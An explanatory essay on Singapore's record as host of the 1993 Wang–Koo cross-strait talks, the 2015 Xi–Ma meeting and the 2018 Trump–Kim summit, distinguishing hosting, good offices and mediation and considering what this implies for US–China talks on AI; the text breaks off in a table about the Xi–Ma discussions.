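# Singapore as host of the Xi–Ma and Trump–Kim meetings, and what that record implies for US–China talks on AI

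## What Singapore has hosted, and what a host state does

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people in Southeast Asia, hosted two closely watched leaders' meetings in the 2010s. In November 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou. In June 2018 the US president, Donald Trump, met Kim Jong Un of North Korea. China and the United States each met a different adversary there, not each other. This is easy to overlook when people cite the two summits as a reason for the United States and China to hold talks in Singapore, on artificial intelligence or anything else. In September 2026 Trump and Xi confirmed that they would meet twice more that year, in China and the United States, as the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

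An older meeting, from 1993, belongs beside the two summits.

| Date | Who met | Level |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Wang Daohan (mainland China) and Koo Chen-fu (Taiwan) | Below the leaders: heads of the two semi-official bodies that handle contacts across the Taiwan Strait |
| 7 November 2015 | Xi Jinping (China) and Ma Ying-jeou (Taiwan) | Leader-level |
| 12 June 2018 | Donald Trump (United States) and Kim Jong Un (North Korea) | Leader-level |

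Three days before Xi and Ma met, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries* (2015), named the 1993 talks (first row) as an earlier direct exchange that it had supported. The 2015 meeting (second row) involved higher-ranking participants. Huang, in *Ma trumpets 'one China,' peace* (2015), reported that no leaders of the two sides had met since 1949.

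### Hosting, good offices and mediation

A host state provides the place, security and logistics for others to meet on its soil, and is not a party to their talks. Switzerland did this in the 1970s for a long phase of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, where the Eastern and Western blocs negotiated.

A week before the 2018 Trump–Kim summit, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described the host's job in *Media Doorstop in Washington D.C.* (2018), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Security came first, followed by venues that were available on the day and whose settings would "convey the appropriate diplomatic signals". Those signals can be hard to get right when the two sides do not recognise each other. Xi and Ma, for instance, addressed each other as "mister", according to Taiwan Today's *Ma, Xi hold historical meeting in Singapore*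 (2015), so neither had to grant the other a president's title. The Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, adds that the host should give both sides equal hospitality and keep its own politics out of the event.

Good offices go a step further, with a third party helping to bring two sides together or carrying messages between them, without proposing terms. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes lists Switzerland's part in the conflict between France and the Algerian independence movement in 1960–1962 as an example. It also cites the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty among American states, under which the third party's role ends once the parties are negotiating directly, though it may sit in if they agree.

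Unlike a host that only provides a venue, a mediator takes an active part in the talks and puts forward its own proposals. The World Bank did this for India and Pakistan in their dispute over the Indus rivers. With the Bank mediating, the two governments agreed in 1952 to have engineers work out ways to increase the region's water supply. Intensive negotiations under the Bank led to a treaty in 1960, and the Bank then joined a group of countries in an agreement to finance the works.

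The distinctions between these roles are less firm than the definitions suggest. UNU-CPR's *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority* (2024), from a United Nations University research centre, notes that "good offices" has no single internationally recognised definition. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Good offices* (2026), uses the term for a range of services that includes both hosting and mediation. Roles can also change during a negotiation. According to the United Nations handbook, the "moderator" in the 1962 talks on West New Guinea came to believe that the secret, informal talks had to produce the agreement itself, although the moderator's initial task was to help the parties draft an agenda. The narrow terms are still worth keeping because they help identify how much of a result one can attribute to the third party. A mediator may have shaped the text of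 an agreement, which a host has usually not seen.

Singapore claims mostly to offer the first of these. In 2015 the foreign ministry said that both sides had asked it to "help facilitate" the meeting and that it was happy to "be the venue". "Facilitate" leans towards good offices, but the two sides had evidently agreed to meet before they made that request. In 2018 Singapore disclaimed a larger role more bluntly. Balakrishnan told reporters in Washington that Singapore was there "to serve tea and coffee", and after the summit the foreign ministry stated in a *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (2018) that Singapore had taken no part in the discussions that led to the joint statement.

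Singapore did a little more than the tea and coffee line suggests. Balakrishnan visited both Washington and Pyongyang before the summit, and Singaporean officials held separate discussions with each side's team. Good offices also normally involve separate meetings with each party, according to the United Nations handbook, but they differ from hosting in what the go-between carries from one meeting to the other. Balakrishnan said in Beijing three days before the summit that North Korean officials had shared some of their "sentiments", but that Singapore was "not privy to the details of the negotiations" (*Edited Transcript of Minister Vivian Balakrishnan's Media Doorstop with Singapore Media*, 2018). This is the host's own account, and Singapore had good reason to look discreet, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

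Singapore has kept to this position since. Asked in May 2026 what part Singapore might play as a neutral channel with North Korea, Balakrishnan said, "We are not putting our hand up to offer any role" (*Wrap-Up Interview with Singapore Media*, 2026). On the United States and China, the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said in September 2025 that "we never see ourselves as an interlocutor", and denied that Singapore was trying to pass messages between them (*Small states 'cannot afford to take sides'*, The Straits Times, 2025). Such states ordinarily wait for a request. The Swiss foreign ministry, for example, lists a request from one or more of the parties among its conditions for stepping in.

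### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the 2018 summit. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as academics and retired officials, who can explore ideas without committing anyone. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, and a Princeton University report that builds on his work says the purpose is to help official leaders by testing possible solutions without "the requirements of formal negotiation". Track 1.5 mixes the two. *Track 1.5 Diplomacy*, from the Institute for Regional Security, describes a non-government organisation creating neutral ground where senior officials and influential thinkers can meet. The officials often attend in a private capacity.

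The scheme fits some cases badly. The negotiators in 1993 came from bodies that were formally not government departments, and they represented governments that would not deal with each other officially. The talks resembled Track 1.5 in form, but the two bodies could sign agreements, which a seminar of experts cannot do.

According to the Princeton report, Track 2 is likely to be less useful when the parties see no interest in negotiating, because nobody will take up the good ideas it produces. Track 2 also needs a venue. Tommy Koh, a former Singaporean ambassador to Washington, has argued that relations between the United States and China soured so far that even their think tanks could not meet bilaterally, and that Singapore could help by hosting, as Iau reported in the South China Morning Post. Koh cited the summits of 2015 and 2018, but each was a leader-level meeting between one of the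 two countries and a different adversary, so they provide rather little evidence about think tanks or about talks between the United States and China.

### The Taiwan Strait in brief

Two of the three meetings in the table concern Taiwan. The Kuomintang, or Chinese Nationalist Party, lost the Chinese civil war to the Communist Party in 1949 and moved its government to the island. The mainland and Taiwan have had different governments ever since, as Goh notes in *China and Taiwan to hold historic summit in Singapore* (2015). The government in Beijing is called the People's Republic of China, while the one in Taipei still uses the older name, the Republic of China.

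Beijing's one-China principle holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic is China's only legal government. Taken literally, this rules out a meeting between two presidents. The 1992 Consensus, named after contacts between the two semi-official bodies that year, made a meeting possible. It holds that both sides of the Strait belong to one China, and the Kuomintang says that each side may interpret in its own way what that China is. Xi and Ma both endorsed it in 2015 but meant different things by it. Xi stressed the one-China principle and Ma the separate interpretations, according to *Historic meeting for Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou in Singapore* (2015). This ambiguity makes the formula workable but also fragile, because it needs a government in Taipei that is willing to use it. The Democratic Progressive Party, which has held Taiwan's presidency since 2016, does not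 accept it.

### Singapore between Taipei, Beijing and Washington

Singapore has had diplomatic relations with Beijing since 3 October 1990 and has none with Taipei, but it calls itself a friend of both. Its own "One China" policy, as of May 2026, includes opposition to Taiwan independence and to "any unilateral moves to change the status quo" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Visit of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Beijing*, 2026). The ministry used nearly the same words about unilateral moves when criticising Taipei in its *MFA Spokesman's Comments on the National Unification Council and National Unification Guidelines* (2006). On its face, the clause would also cover a move by Beijing.

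Singapore defines its own "One China" policy, which is distinct from Beijing's one-China principle. After Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Xi in Peru in November 2024, China's statement said Singapore abided by the one-China principle, while Singapore's statement referred to its "One China" policy; Focus Taiwan compared the two. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister defended calling the Chinese version "erroneous" (Taipei Times, 2024). China's foreign ministry used "principle" again in *Wang Yi Meets with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025). However, *China ready to promote practical cooperation with Singapore*, a Chinese report on the Gansu provincial government's site about talks between Balakrishnan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, describes Balakrishnan as adhering to the one-China "policy".

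Singapore has real but unofficial ties with Taiwan. Its armed forces have trained there, and in November 2016 China impounded Singaporean military vehicles on their way home from an exercise on the island. The stated reason was customs violations, but according to *Threading the Needle*, a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, many observers suspected that China was irritated by Singapore's statements on international law after a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China protested in early 2024 when Singapore congratulated Taiwan's newly elected president, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) told Parliament that it had responded by restating its policy. Taipei also complained in October 2025, voicing "grave concerns" because Wong had repeated Singapore's opposition to Taiwan independence (Taipei Times, 2025).

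Singapore's ties with Washington are military as well as commercial. It gives US forces access to its air and naval bases, supports rotational deployments and exchanges intelligence. The Belfer Center puts cumulative US investment in Singapore at more than $467 billion in 2025. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013. Wong told The Economist in May 2024 that the country is neither pro-China nor pro-America but "pro-Singapore" (The Star, 2024).

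That is different from neutrality, a word Singapore's government has both used and objected to. In June 2018 Balakrishnan called the country "neutral, reliable, trustworthy and secure". In February 2024 another *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs corrected a member of Parliament who had spoken of "diplomatic neutrality", saying that national interests and principles drive the policy. Both statements can be true, because a state may be even-handed between two visitors over a quarrel that is not its own, as Singapore was between the United States and North Korea, without being equally distant from everyone on every issue. Its standing therefore has to be judged dispute by dispute. On AI, there is recent evidence that Singapore is close to the United States. In December 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, was "very impressed"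 with its cooperation on new export control rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026).

### Three questions for each case

Three questions make the meetings comparable: who wanted each meeting and who picked the place, why each side accepted it, and what the two sides agreed to and how much of it lasted.

The state that hosts a meeting is often not the one that sought it. Singapore did not volunteer to host the Trump–Kim summit in 2018. The two sides chose it themselves and it was "informed after the fact", Balakrishnan told the BBC (*Interview with BBC*, 2018). If that is right, the choice is evidence of what Washington and Pyongyang wanted, but not that Singapore can persuade reluctant governments to talk.

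Official reasons for why the visitors accepted Singapore as host tend to flatter it. Singapore's ministry cited the country's political neutrality. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *And the winner is* also mentioned how far Kim's aircraft could fly. Practical reasons like this may not apply to another pair of visitors, so it matters which reasons led to the choice.

A host tends to count the meeting itself as a result. On the day Xi and Ma met, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) called the meeting successful and said it had set a precedent for the two sides' top leaders to engage each other directly. Readers can check whether later leaders followed that precedent, but the answer reflects mainly on the visitors. According to the United Nations handbook, the outcome of even full good offices "depends entirely upon the attitude of the parties".

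## The 1993 Wang–Koo talks

In November 1987 Taiwan's government began to let residents visit relatives on the mainland, after almost 38 years of separation. Trade and travel grew quickly, and so did smuggling, illegal migration, crime at sea and disputes over inheritance and marriage. Someone had to deal with these problems, but Taipei's policy towards Beijing was "no contact, no negotiation, no compromise", according to Zhang and Liu's article on the two bodies that eventually did so.

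The two governments also disagreed about who should talk to whom. Taipei wanted talks between two equal political entities within one Chinese state. *Halbamtliche "chinesisch-chinesische" Verhandlungen auf hoher Ebene in Singapur* (1993), in the German chronicle China aktuell, reports that Beijing regarded Taipei as a local government and preferred talks between the Communist Party and the Kuomintang. At first the two sides' Red Cross societies negotiated instead. In September 1990, on the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen, they agreed on how to send back illegal migrants and criminals.

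Taiwan then set up the Straits Exchange Foundation, which opened in March 1991, and the mainland followed that December with the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits. Chen and Cohen (2019), in *China-Taiwan Relations Re-examined*, call them "white-glove" organisations because they let the governments do business without official contact. Both were legally private, but the governments funded them and told them what to negotiate. Koo Chen-fu, the chairman of Taiwan's foundation, was a billionaire businessman with a seat on a top Kuomintang committee. Wang Daohan, the chairman of the mainland's association, was a former mayor of Shanghai. Each was on good personal terms with his own side's leader, Lee Teng-hui in Taipei and Jiang Zemin in Beijing.

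### What the 1992 contacts settled

Lower-level teams from the two bodies met in Beijing in March 1992 to discuss how to authenticate documents and trace lost registered mail. The mainland side insisted on a statement about "one China", and the Taiwanese side answered that such technical matters should not involve politics. The teams met again in Hong Kong from 28 to 30 October, where each rejected the other's formulas. Just before they parted, the Taiwanese team suggested that each side state its own position orally, but the meeting ended without a conclusion.

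The foundation repeated its suggestion by letter on 3 November, and the association accepted it in writing on 16 November, adding that practical negotiations would not touch the political meaning of "one China". This exchange is the basis of what a Kuomintang official, eight years later, named the 1992 Consensus. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quotes a former vice chairman of Taiwan's foundation, Chiu Chin-yi, as saying that the consensus made the Singapore talks possible. Chen and Cohen argue that the two sides never agreed about "one China". The disagreement matters less for the 1993 talks than it seems, since they could go ahead because both sides were willing to leave the subject alone.

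The talks then moved quickly. On 10 April 1993 Chiu, then the foundation's secretary-general, and Tang Shubei, a vice chairman of the association, agreed on an agenda for Koo and Wang and initialled finished texts on documents and registered mail. Beijing had given up its demand to write the one-China principle into the agreements, a concession that China aktuell considered decisive.

### Lee Kuan Yew and the choice of Singapore

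The association had originally invited Koo to visit the mainland. According to Ying (2020), in the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, the foundation instead agreed with China's president, Yang Shangkun, who was visiting Singapore at the time, to hold the talks there. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990 and by then senior minister, acted as go-between. Ying calls this *woxuan*, the usual Chinese term for good offices. If the account is right, Lee did more than a host needs to do, but the account is brief and was published 27 years after the talks.

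Other writers agree that Lee helped but differ on how much initiative Singapore took. The commentator Du, in *A trusted friend to both Beijing and Taipei*, credits Lee with facilitating the talks and writes that Singapore "chose to host" them, whereas in 2015 the two sides chose Singapore. Lu writes in *Landmark talks in the Lion City* that the two sides also chose Singapore in 1993, because it was a neutral party with a reputable government. Both accounts could be partly true, for instance if Lee offered Singapore as the venue and the two sides accepted.

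Lee was unusually well placed to make such an offer because by 1993 he had access to the leadership on both sides. In 1965 he had asked Chiang Ching-kuo, a future president of Taiwan, for land and instructors to help train Singapore's new army, according to Wu's (2007) review of Singapore's Taiwan policy. Taiwan Review's *Flexible Diplomacy* (1989) records that he welcomed Lee Teng-hui on an official visit in March 1989 and called it an honour that Singapore was the first country the Taiwanese president had chosen. Singapore opened diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1990.

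A third-country venue also avoided a problem of status. Junior negotiators had already met in Beijing without much trouble, but a trip there by Koo, a confidant of Taiwan's president, might have looked like a provincial delegation visiting the capital.

### Staging equality

Koo and Wang took separate lifts to the meeting room and timed them to arrive together, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *China's Xi and Taiwan's Ma balance delicate diplomacy in Singapore talks*. They signed the agreements on 29 April in the auditorium of a building named after the shipping company Neptune Orient Lines. The ceremony lasted 20 minutes, according to the National Archives of Singapore's *Chairman of China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits* (1993).

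The two sides compromised on the date by writing only the day and month on the documents, because Taiwan's official calendar counts years from the founding of the Republic of China. Agreements between the two bodies also omit the words "China", "Taiwan" and "government" and use "parties" or "both sides of the Strait" instead. Mainland writers usually put Wang's name first when referring to the talks, while Taiwanese writers usually put Koo's first.

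Beijing gave up little in all this. It maintained that Taiwan was a province and that the central government would never deal with it as an equal. But neither chairman formally represented a government, so Wang could treat Koo as his counterpart without abandoning that position.

### The four agreements

Hsieh and Tsai (2009), in *Cross-Strait Agreements*, reproduce all four texts.

| Agreement | What it did | What became of it |
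|---|---|---|
| Use and verification of notarised certificates | Let each side check that papers from the other were genuine | Still in daily use in 2017 |
| Registered mail | Provided for tracing lost items and paying compensation | The two sides added an agreement on direct postal service in 2008 |
| Contacts and meetings | Set up regular meetings and liaison between the two bodies | Interrupted in 1995 and again in 1999; revived in 2008 |
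| Joint agreement | Listed subjects for later talks, including smuggling, illegal migration, fishing disputes and intellectual property | Agreements on crime and intellectual property followed by 2010 |

The agreement on certificates is the most routine of the four and has the clearest record of use. The Straits Exchange Foundation's guide to using Taiwanese documents on the mainland (2016) explains the procedure. Someone selling a flat on the mainland, for example, takes the Taiwanese papers to a notary in Taiwan, who issues a certified original and sends a copy to the foundation. The foundation forwards the copy to the notaries' association in the relevant mainland province. This takes about a month. A mainland office that doubts the original can then have the association compare it with the copy.

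The foundation checks mainland certificates in the same way. According to its 2017 instructions for counter applications, staff compared each certificate with a copy sent from across the Strait and could normally confirm a match within an hour, for a fee of 300 Taiwan dollars. By then Beijing had suspended official contacts with Taiwan's government.

Verification also continued during the earlier breakdown. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2006), in a report for Taiwan's public health insurer, describe how patients who had needed emergency treatment on the mainland had to have the foundation verify their medical papers before they could claim the money back. Mainland cases made up about 70 percent of all claims for emergency care outside the insurer's territory, and their number had grown by roughly 60 percent in a year. Ordinary people needed verification even while the political channel was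 closed, and using it did not require either government to say anything about sovereignty.

### How much of this was Singapore's doing

The Wang–Koo talks produced four signed agreements, the most of any cross-strait meeting in Singapore. Xi and Ma signed none in 2015. But officials had initialled two of the four texts 19 days before Koo and Wang signed them, so the chairmen could have signed those two in any city that both would enter. The other two, on contacts and on future subjects, are better evidence that the meeting itself achieved something. *China, Taiwan Talks Seen as Step Toward Reunification* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that on the opening day spokesmen announced progress on practical issues, including a decision to hold regular meetings.

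The talks failed where the two sides had not already narrowed their differences, and meeting in a neutral city with a well-connected host did not visibly help. In his opening remarks Wang called for direct transport, trade and postal links, which were not on the agenda. Chiu criticised him for raising a political issue, and the Taiwanese delegation refused to respond. Taiwan wanted an agreement to protect its companies' investments on the mainland, which Chiu put at $7 billion to $8 billion, including indirect investment. The association declined, saying that Taiwan's own rules forbade its companies to invest directly. The foundation then refused to commit to further steps on economic exchange.

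Both delegations insisted that the talks were technical but also said that closer economic ties would help reunification in the long run. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party took the second claim seriously and, having been refused a place in the talks, sent 12 uninvited observers to Singapore. Their leader, Shih Ming-teh, warned that the Kuomintang might be walking into a trap. Chiu replied that Taiwan would yield nothing and was only trying to solve administrative problems. The narrow agenda made agreement possible, but it did not convince the opposition that the talks were only technical.

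### The channel after 1993

Jiang Zemin called the meeting "successful and fruitful" a week after the signing, and Beijing Review (2014) later credited it with establishing a negotiating mechanism "based on the one-China principle". That reading is generous, because Beijing had agreed to leave the principle out of the agreements. Ma (2015), in *Opening remarks by President Ma Ying-jeou*, made a similar claim without citing the principle, saying that the agreements laid the groundwork for institutionalised talks. At the time, China aktuell called the talks a small step and predicted a long and thorny road.

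Routine talks between the two bodies continued until 1995, when the United States let Lee Teng-hui visit Cornell University, his alma mater. Beijing responded with missile tests in the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. Koo travelled to the mainland in October 1998 and met Wang in Shanghai. Pacific Forum's *Koo-Wang Talks* described the resumption as long overdue. The talks stopped again in 1999, after Lee spoke of a "special state-to-state relationship" with China, which implied that Taiwan was a separate country. They did not resume under Chen Shui-bian, the first president from the Democratic Progressive Party, who did not accept that there had been a consensus in 1992.

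Lee Kuan Yew could not repair this, despite his standing with both sides. During the 1996 missile crisis he appealed publicly for calm, noting that Chinese leaders called him an old friend and adding, "I am an older friend of Taiwan." China's vice-premier, Qian Qichen, replied that the matter was internal and did not involve outsiders, according to *Singapore Venue of Choice* (2015), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Beijing had accepted Lee's help in arranging a meeting but did not want his opinion on the dispute.

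The channel reopened after Taiwan's voters elected Ma Ying-jeou in 2008. Ma accepted the Kuomintang's version of the 1992 Consensus, and within three months of taking office his government had the two bodies negotiating again, according to a Taiwanese government report republished by the USC U.S.-China Institute. They met in Beijing on 12 and 13 June and agreed on weekend charter flights and visits by mainland tourists (Beijing Review, 2008). In November they signed four more agreements in Taipei, covering direct shipping, daily charter flights, direct post and food safety (Taipei Times, 2008). Wang had asked for much the same transport and postal links in Singapore 15 years earlier, but Taiwan's delegation had refused to discuss them. Taiwan's position changed because it had a new government that wanted different things from Beijing.

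Between 2008 and 2015 the two bodies concluded 23 agreements, nearly six times as many as in 1993, and their talks no longer needed a third country to host them. The arrangement still depended on politics. When Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party became president in 2016 and declined to endorse the 1992 Consensus, Beijing suspended official contacts and limited its implementation of many of the agreements.

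According to Du, Lee Kuan Yew conceded in his later years that Singapore's role would become irrelevant now that Beijing and Taipei were speaking to each other regularly, and Singapore was surprised when Xi and Ma decided to meet there.

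## The 2015 meeting between Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou

Xi and Ma met on the afternoon of Saturday 7 November 2015 at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore. They talked for about an hour and then had dinner. Ma's first choice of venue had been the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific, where he had tried for two years to meet Xi.

### From APEC to Singapore

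APEC appealed to Taipei because its members join as economies rather than states, which puts Taiwan on the same footing as China. Each year the host invites Taiwan's president, who by custom declines and sends an envoy. In practice, the envoy must be acceptable to Beijing. Takeuchi (2015), of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, writes that hosts and Beijing had blocked a former vice-president and the speaker of Taiwan's parliament from serving as envoys in the 2000s. Ma's attendance alone would have been a diplomatic success for Taiwan, whatever Xi said to him.

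In August 2013 Ma announced that he wanted to attend the 2014 APEC summit in Beijing and see Xi there. That October, Wang Yu-chi, head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, met Zhang Zhijun, head of the mainland's Taiwan Affairs Office, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Bali. The two addressed each other by their official titles, the Taipei Times reported. Ma later traced the idea of a leaders' meeting to this encounter, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office in *President Ma holds press conference for local and international journalists* (2015). Two days after seeing Xi, he added that Beijing had suggested it first. He was answering questions about why he had met Xi with only six months left in office, so he had a reason to stress how old the idea was and who had started it.

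The two governments wanted different things from a meeting. When Wang visited the mainland in February 2014, he pressed for Ma to attend APEC, while Beijing wanted to negotiate a peace agreement, which many people in Taiwan feared would lead to unification. Ma repeated his proposal that July while visiting El Salvador (photograph in *Officials dismiss reported Ma, Xi meeting agreement*, Taipei Times, 2015). Beijing turned it down in September, according to an unnamed source quoted by Goh. Focus Taiwan reported that King Pu-tsung, a former secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, blamed the failure on Ma's insistence on APEC.

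In February 2015, Chang Hsien-yao, a former deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, claimed that Taiwan's government had also considered holding the meeting on Kinmen, an island it controls just off the mainland coast. Chang said the government had even chosen a present for Xi, a kitchen knife made from shells that mainland forces once fired at the island. The Presidential Office denied this.

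Andrew Hsia, Wang's successor at the Mainland Affairs Council, met Zhang in Guangzhou on 14 October 2015 (Ma gave the date as the 13th). After their formal talks, they took an evening cruise on the Pearl River, where they had the conversation that led to the Singapore meeting. The organisers had added the cruise only two days before, and Takeuchi suspects that they wanted a place where outsiders could not listen.

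At a press conference on 4 November, Hsia described the conversation. Zhang raised the idea of a leaders' meeting, and Hsia suggested Manila, where APEC's leaders were due to gather on 18 and 19 November. Zhang said Manila was not suitable. Hsia then remembered the 1993 talks and proposed Singapore. Zhang replied, "We can consider this."

Hsia explained in the South China Morning Post's *Manila was Taiwan's first choice as venue for historic presidential summit* that Beijing objected to Manila because it was concerned that a meeting at an international summit might imply that Taiwan was a separate state. Goh offers a second reason, China's poor relations with the Philippines over the South China Sea. Hsia's explanation is more convincing, because Beijing had also refused a meeting at APEC a year earlier, when it was the host.

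Zhang told reporters only that the choice of Singapore followed "various considerations", according to Shanghai Daily's *Xi-Ma meeting breakthrough in cross-Strait ties*. The claim that Taipei named the city therefore relies on one Taiwanese minister, who had an interest in showing that Ma was not simply going where Beijing told him to. The claim that Beijing took the initiative has better support. *A Meeting and a Campaign* (Brown and Scott, 2016) attributes the initiative to Xi personally. Press reports cited by Takeuchi add that Xi's side first obtained the consent of his predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, and assured them that the meeting would not depart from the one-China principle.

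According to the timeline in Ma's (2015) *Remarks by President Ma at international news conference*, the two governments reached agreement on 3 November. That afternoon Ma telephoned the speaker of parliament, Wang Jin-pyng, to say that three officials would call the next morning about an important matter, but did not say what it was. Late that evening the Liberty Times, a newspaper sympathetic to the opposition Democratic Progressive Party, was the first to report the planned meeting, and the Presidential Office confirmed it the same night. Eric Chu, the Kuomintang's chairman and presidential candidate, had not known about it either, although Taiwan's foreign minister had already briefed the United States.

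On 4 November, Singapore's foreign ministry said that both sides had asked for help. Singapore may have been involved earlier, since Takeuchi cites press reports that it had been ready to act as a go-between since 2013, and that its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, agreed to help when Ma came in March 2015 to mourn Lee Kuan Yew. This would amount to modest good offices. However, Du remarked that Singapore was surprised, and Chong (2015), a Singaporean scholar, considered it an exaggeration to say Singapore initiated or coordinated the summit. The accounts are compatible if Lee made a general promise in March and heard the details only in the autumn. Lee himself claimed only "a modest role in providing the venue". Ma gave him more credit, telling him that "none of this could have happened" without him and his father, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tea and pastries after making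 history*.

### Why each side accepted the place

Xi was already due in Singapore for a state visit marking 25 years of diplomatic relations, which gave him a reason for the trip unrelated to Taiwan. Governments fix a head of state's programme well in advance, so adding an event at short notice requires a host who will rearrange the programme and keep quiet about it. Takeuchi notes that few countries could do both for these two visitors. Li Mingjiang, an analyst at RSIS, likewise said there were "not many choices of venue" for a meeting at this level.

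Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the meeting "separate" from Xi's state visit, but it took place on the last day of that visit. On 7 November Xi opened a cultural centre, gave a lecture, held talks and had lunch with Lee, met Ma and flew home in the evening. The ministry's *MFA Press Statement* (2015) says that during the official talks he thanked Singapore for facilitating the meeting with Ma. The timing may not have been purely coincidental, since a Taiwanese newspaper cited by Takeuchi reported that Beijing gave priority to finding a date for the Ma meeting and fitted the Singapore programme around it.

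Meeting abroad was still a concession by Beijing. Jiang Zemin had raised the possibility of a leaders' meeting in January 1995, but none took place for 20 years. In *Beijing to Taipei, via Singapore*, Corcuff (2016) explains that this was partly because Beijing was reluctant to meet in a third country and Taipei would not send its president to the mainland unless Beijing recognised him as a head of state. Brown and Scott find it significant that it was Beijing that proposed meeting outside China.

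Meeting in Singapore gave Taipei publicity it could not have had in Beijing. Ma held his own press conference, where foreign journalists addressed him as "Mr. President" or "President Ma". Corcuff writes that this had never happened before.

The location also helped Ma reconcile the meeting with an earlier promise. In 2011 he had ruled out meeting China's leader during his presidency unless it was necessary and the public supported it, according to a colleague of Goh's at The Straits Times. In an unofficial transcript published as Taiwan Next's *Ma-Xi Meeting*, Ma replied that the promise applied only to meetings on the mainland.

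Many supporters of Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party thought Singapore was on China's side rather than neutral, Takeuchi writes. In 2004 Singapore's foreign minister had gone out of his way to support the one-China principle at the United Nations. Taiwan's foreign minister responded by comparing Singapore to a piece of snot, and later apologised for the language but not for the criticism. To people who remembered this, a meeting during the celebrations of Singapore's diplomatic ties with Beijing could look humiliating.

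An incident at the hotel door gave them some grounds for complaint. Taiwan's Presidential Office had issued its reporters press passes dated by the Republic of China calendar, and the Singaporean side kept the reporters out until they had new passes with Western dates. China has long asked other countries to apply such rules, but here the host enforced one against one of its two guests. In 1993 Koo and Wang had dealt with the same problem themselves by leaving the year off their documents.

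Du sees the choice of Singapore partly as a reward from Beijing. Lee Hsien Loong had angered China in 2004 by visiting Taiwan shortly before he became prime minister. In 2015 he had tea with Ma after the meeting and posted a photograph on Facebook, and Beijing did not seem to mind.

### Protocol

Xi and Ma met as "leaders of the two sides" and called each other "mister". One alternative was to meet as party leaders, as Hu Jintao and Lien Chan, then chairman of the Kuomintang, had done in April 2005. This would not have worked for Ma, as deLisle explains in *Mr. Xi Meets Mr. Ma for a Singapore Fling*, because it would have turned an elected president into the representative of an unpopular party. Ma was also no longer the party's chairman. The title "President Ma", however, suggested more equality than Beijing would accept.

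Ma said that the arrangement achieved "real parity and dignity" and followed his formula of "mutual non-recognition of sovereignty, and mutual non-denial of governing authority", while Zhang said that it was in line with the one-China principle. Neither leader wore any political insignia, according to China-US Focus.

Shanghai Daily reported in *Leaders chat over simple dinner* that the two men sat at a round table so that nobody had to take the host's seat at the head of a rectangular one. Ma sat on Xi's right, according to the South China Morning Post's *Presidents enjoy a spirited parting dinner*. Xi brought a spirit from Guizhou province, and Ma brought drinks from two groups of Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland coast. Ma told reporters on the flight home that they had split the bill, which meant neither man was formally the other's guest. He also said that they had talked about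 Kinmen's knives, and that Xi knew what they were made of.

Accounts differ on whether Ma publicly used the Kuomintang's usual phrase for the 1992 Consensus, "one China, respective interpretations". Just before the meeting, a Liberty Times reporter wrote that Ma was thinking of dropping the second half. Huang, who was in Singapore for the Taipei Times, reported that Ma did drop it, and Brown and Scott agree that he omitted it in public and used it only in private. Yet the English text of Ma's opening remarks on the Presidential Office's website contains the phrase.

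According to his office's transcript, *Opening remarks by President Ma at an international press conference*, Ma told reporters afterwards that he had said "Republic of China" in full in the private session. Brown and Scott think this mattered because Xi had listened to the words. But the Taiwanese media focused on what Ma had said in front of the cameras, and he lost control of the story at home.

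### What they discussed

Two days before the meeting, Ma announced that the two sides would sign no agreement and issue no joint statement. Each would put out its own press release, and the two would be "separate but compatible." DeLisle reads the promise as a response to fierce criticism in Taiwan. Without a shared document, the two sides also didn't have to decide how to write their governments' names on one.

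Xi made four points, which Chen, Meng and Wang (2015) set out in *Xi Jinping Meets with Ma Ying-jeou*, the official report by the state news agency Xinhua:

1. Both sides should hold to the 1992 Consensus and oppose Taiwan independence.
2. They should continue the "peaceful development" of relations.
3. They should do more for the well-being of people on both sides.
4. They should work together for the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation.

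Brown and Scott read the order as deliberate. Xi had made the same points in March with peaceful development first. At the meeting, two months before Taiwan's election, he moved the 1992 Consensus to the top. He warned that without the consensus, the boat of peaceful development might "even capsize". He also said that Beijing would deal with any Taiwanese party that accepted the consensus, whatever that party had advocated before.

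Ma's five points overlapped with these. He also began with the 1992 Consensus, then called for reducing hostility, expanding exchanges, setting up a hotline and cooperating for prosperity. He was more specific than Xi about what he wanted. Most of the replies below come from Ma's account, because Xi left the press conference to Zhang.

| What Ma raised | Xi's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
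| Missiles deployed against Taiwan | In principle they did not target Taiwan | Taiwan's defence ministry repeated within days that they did |
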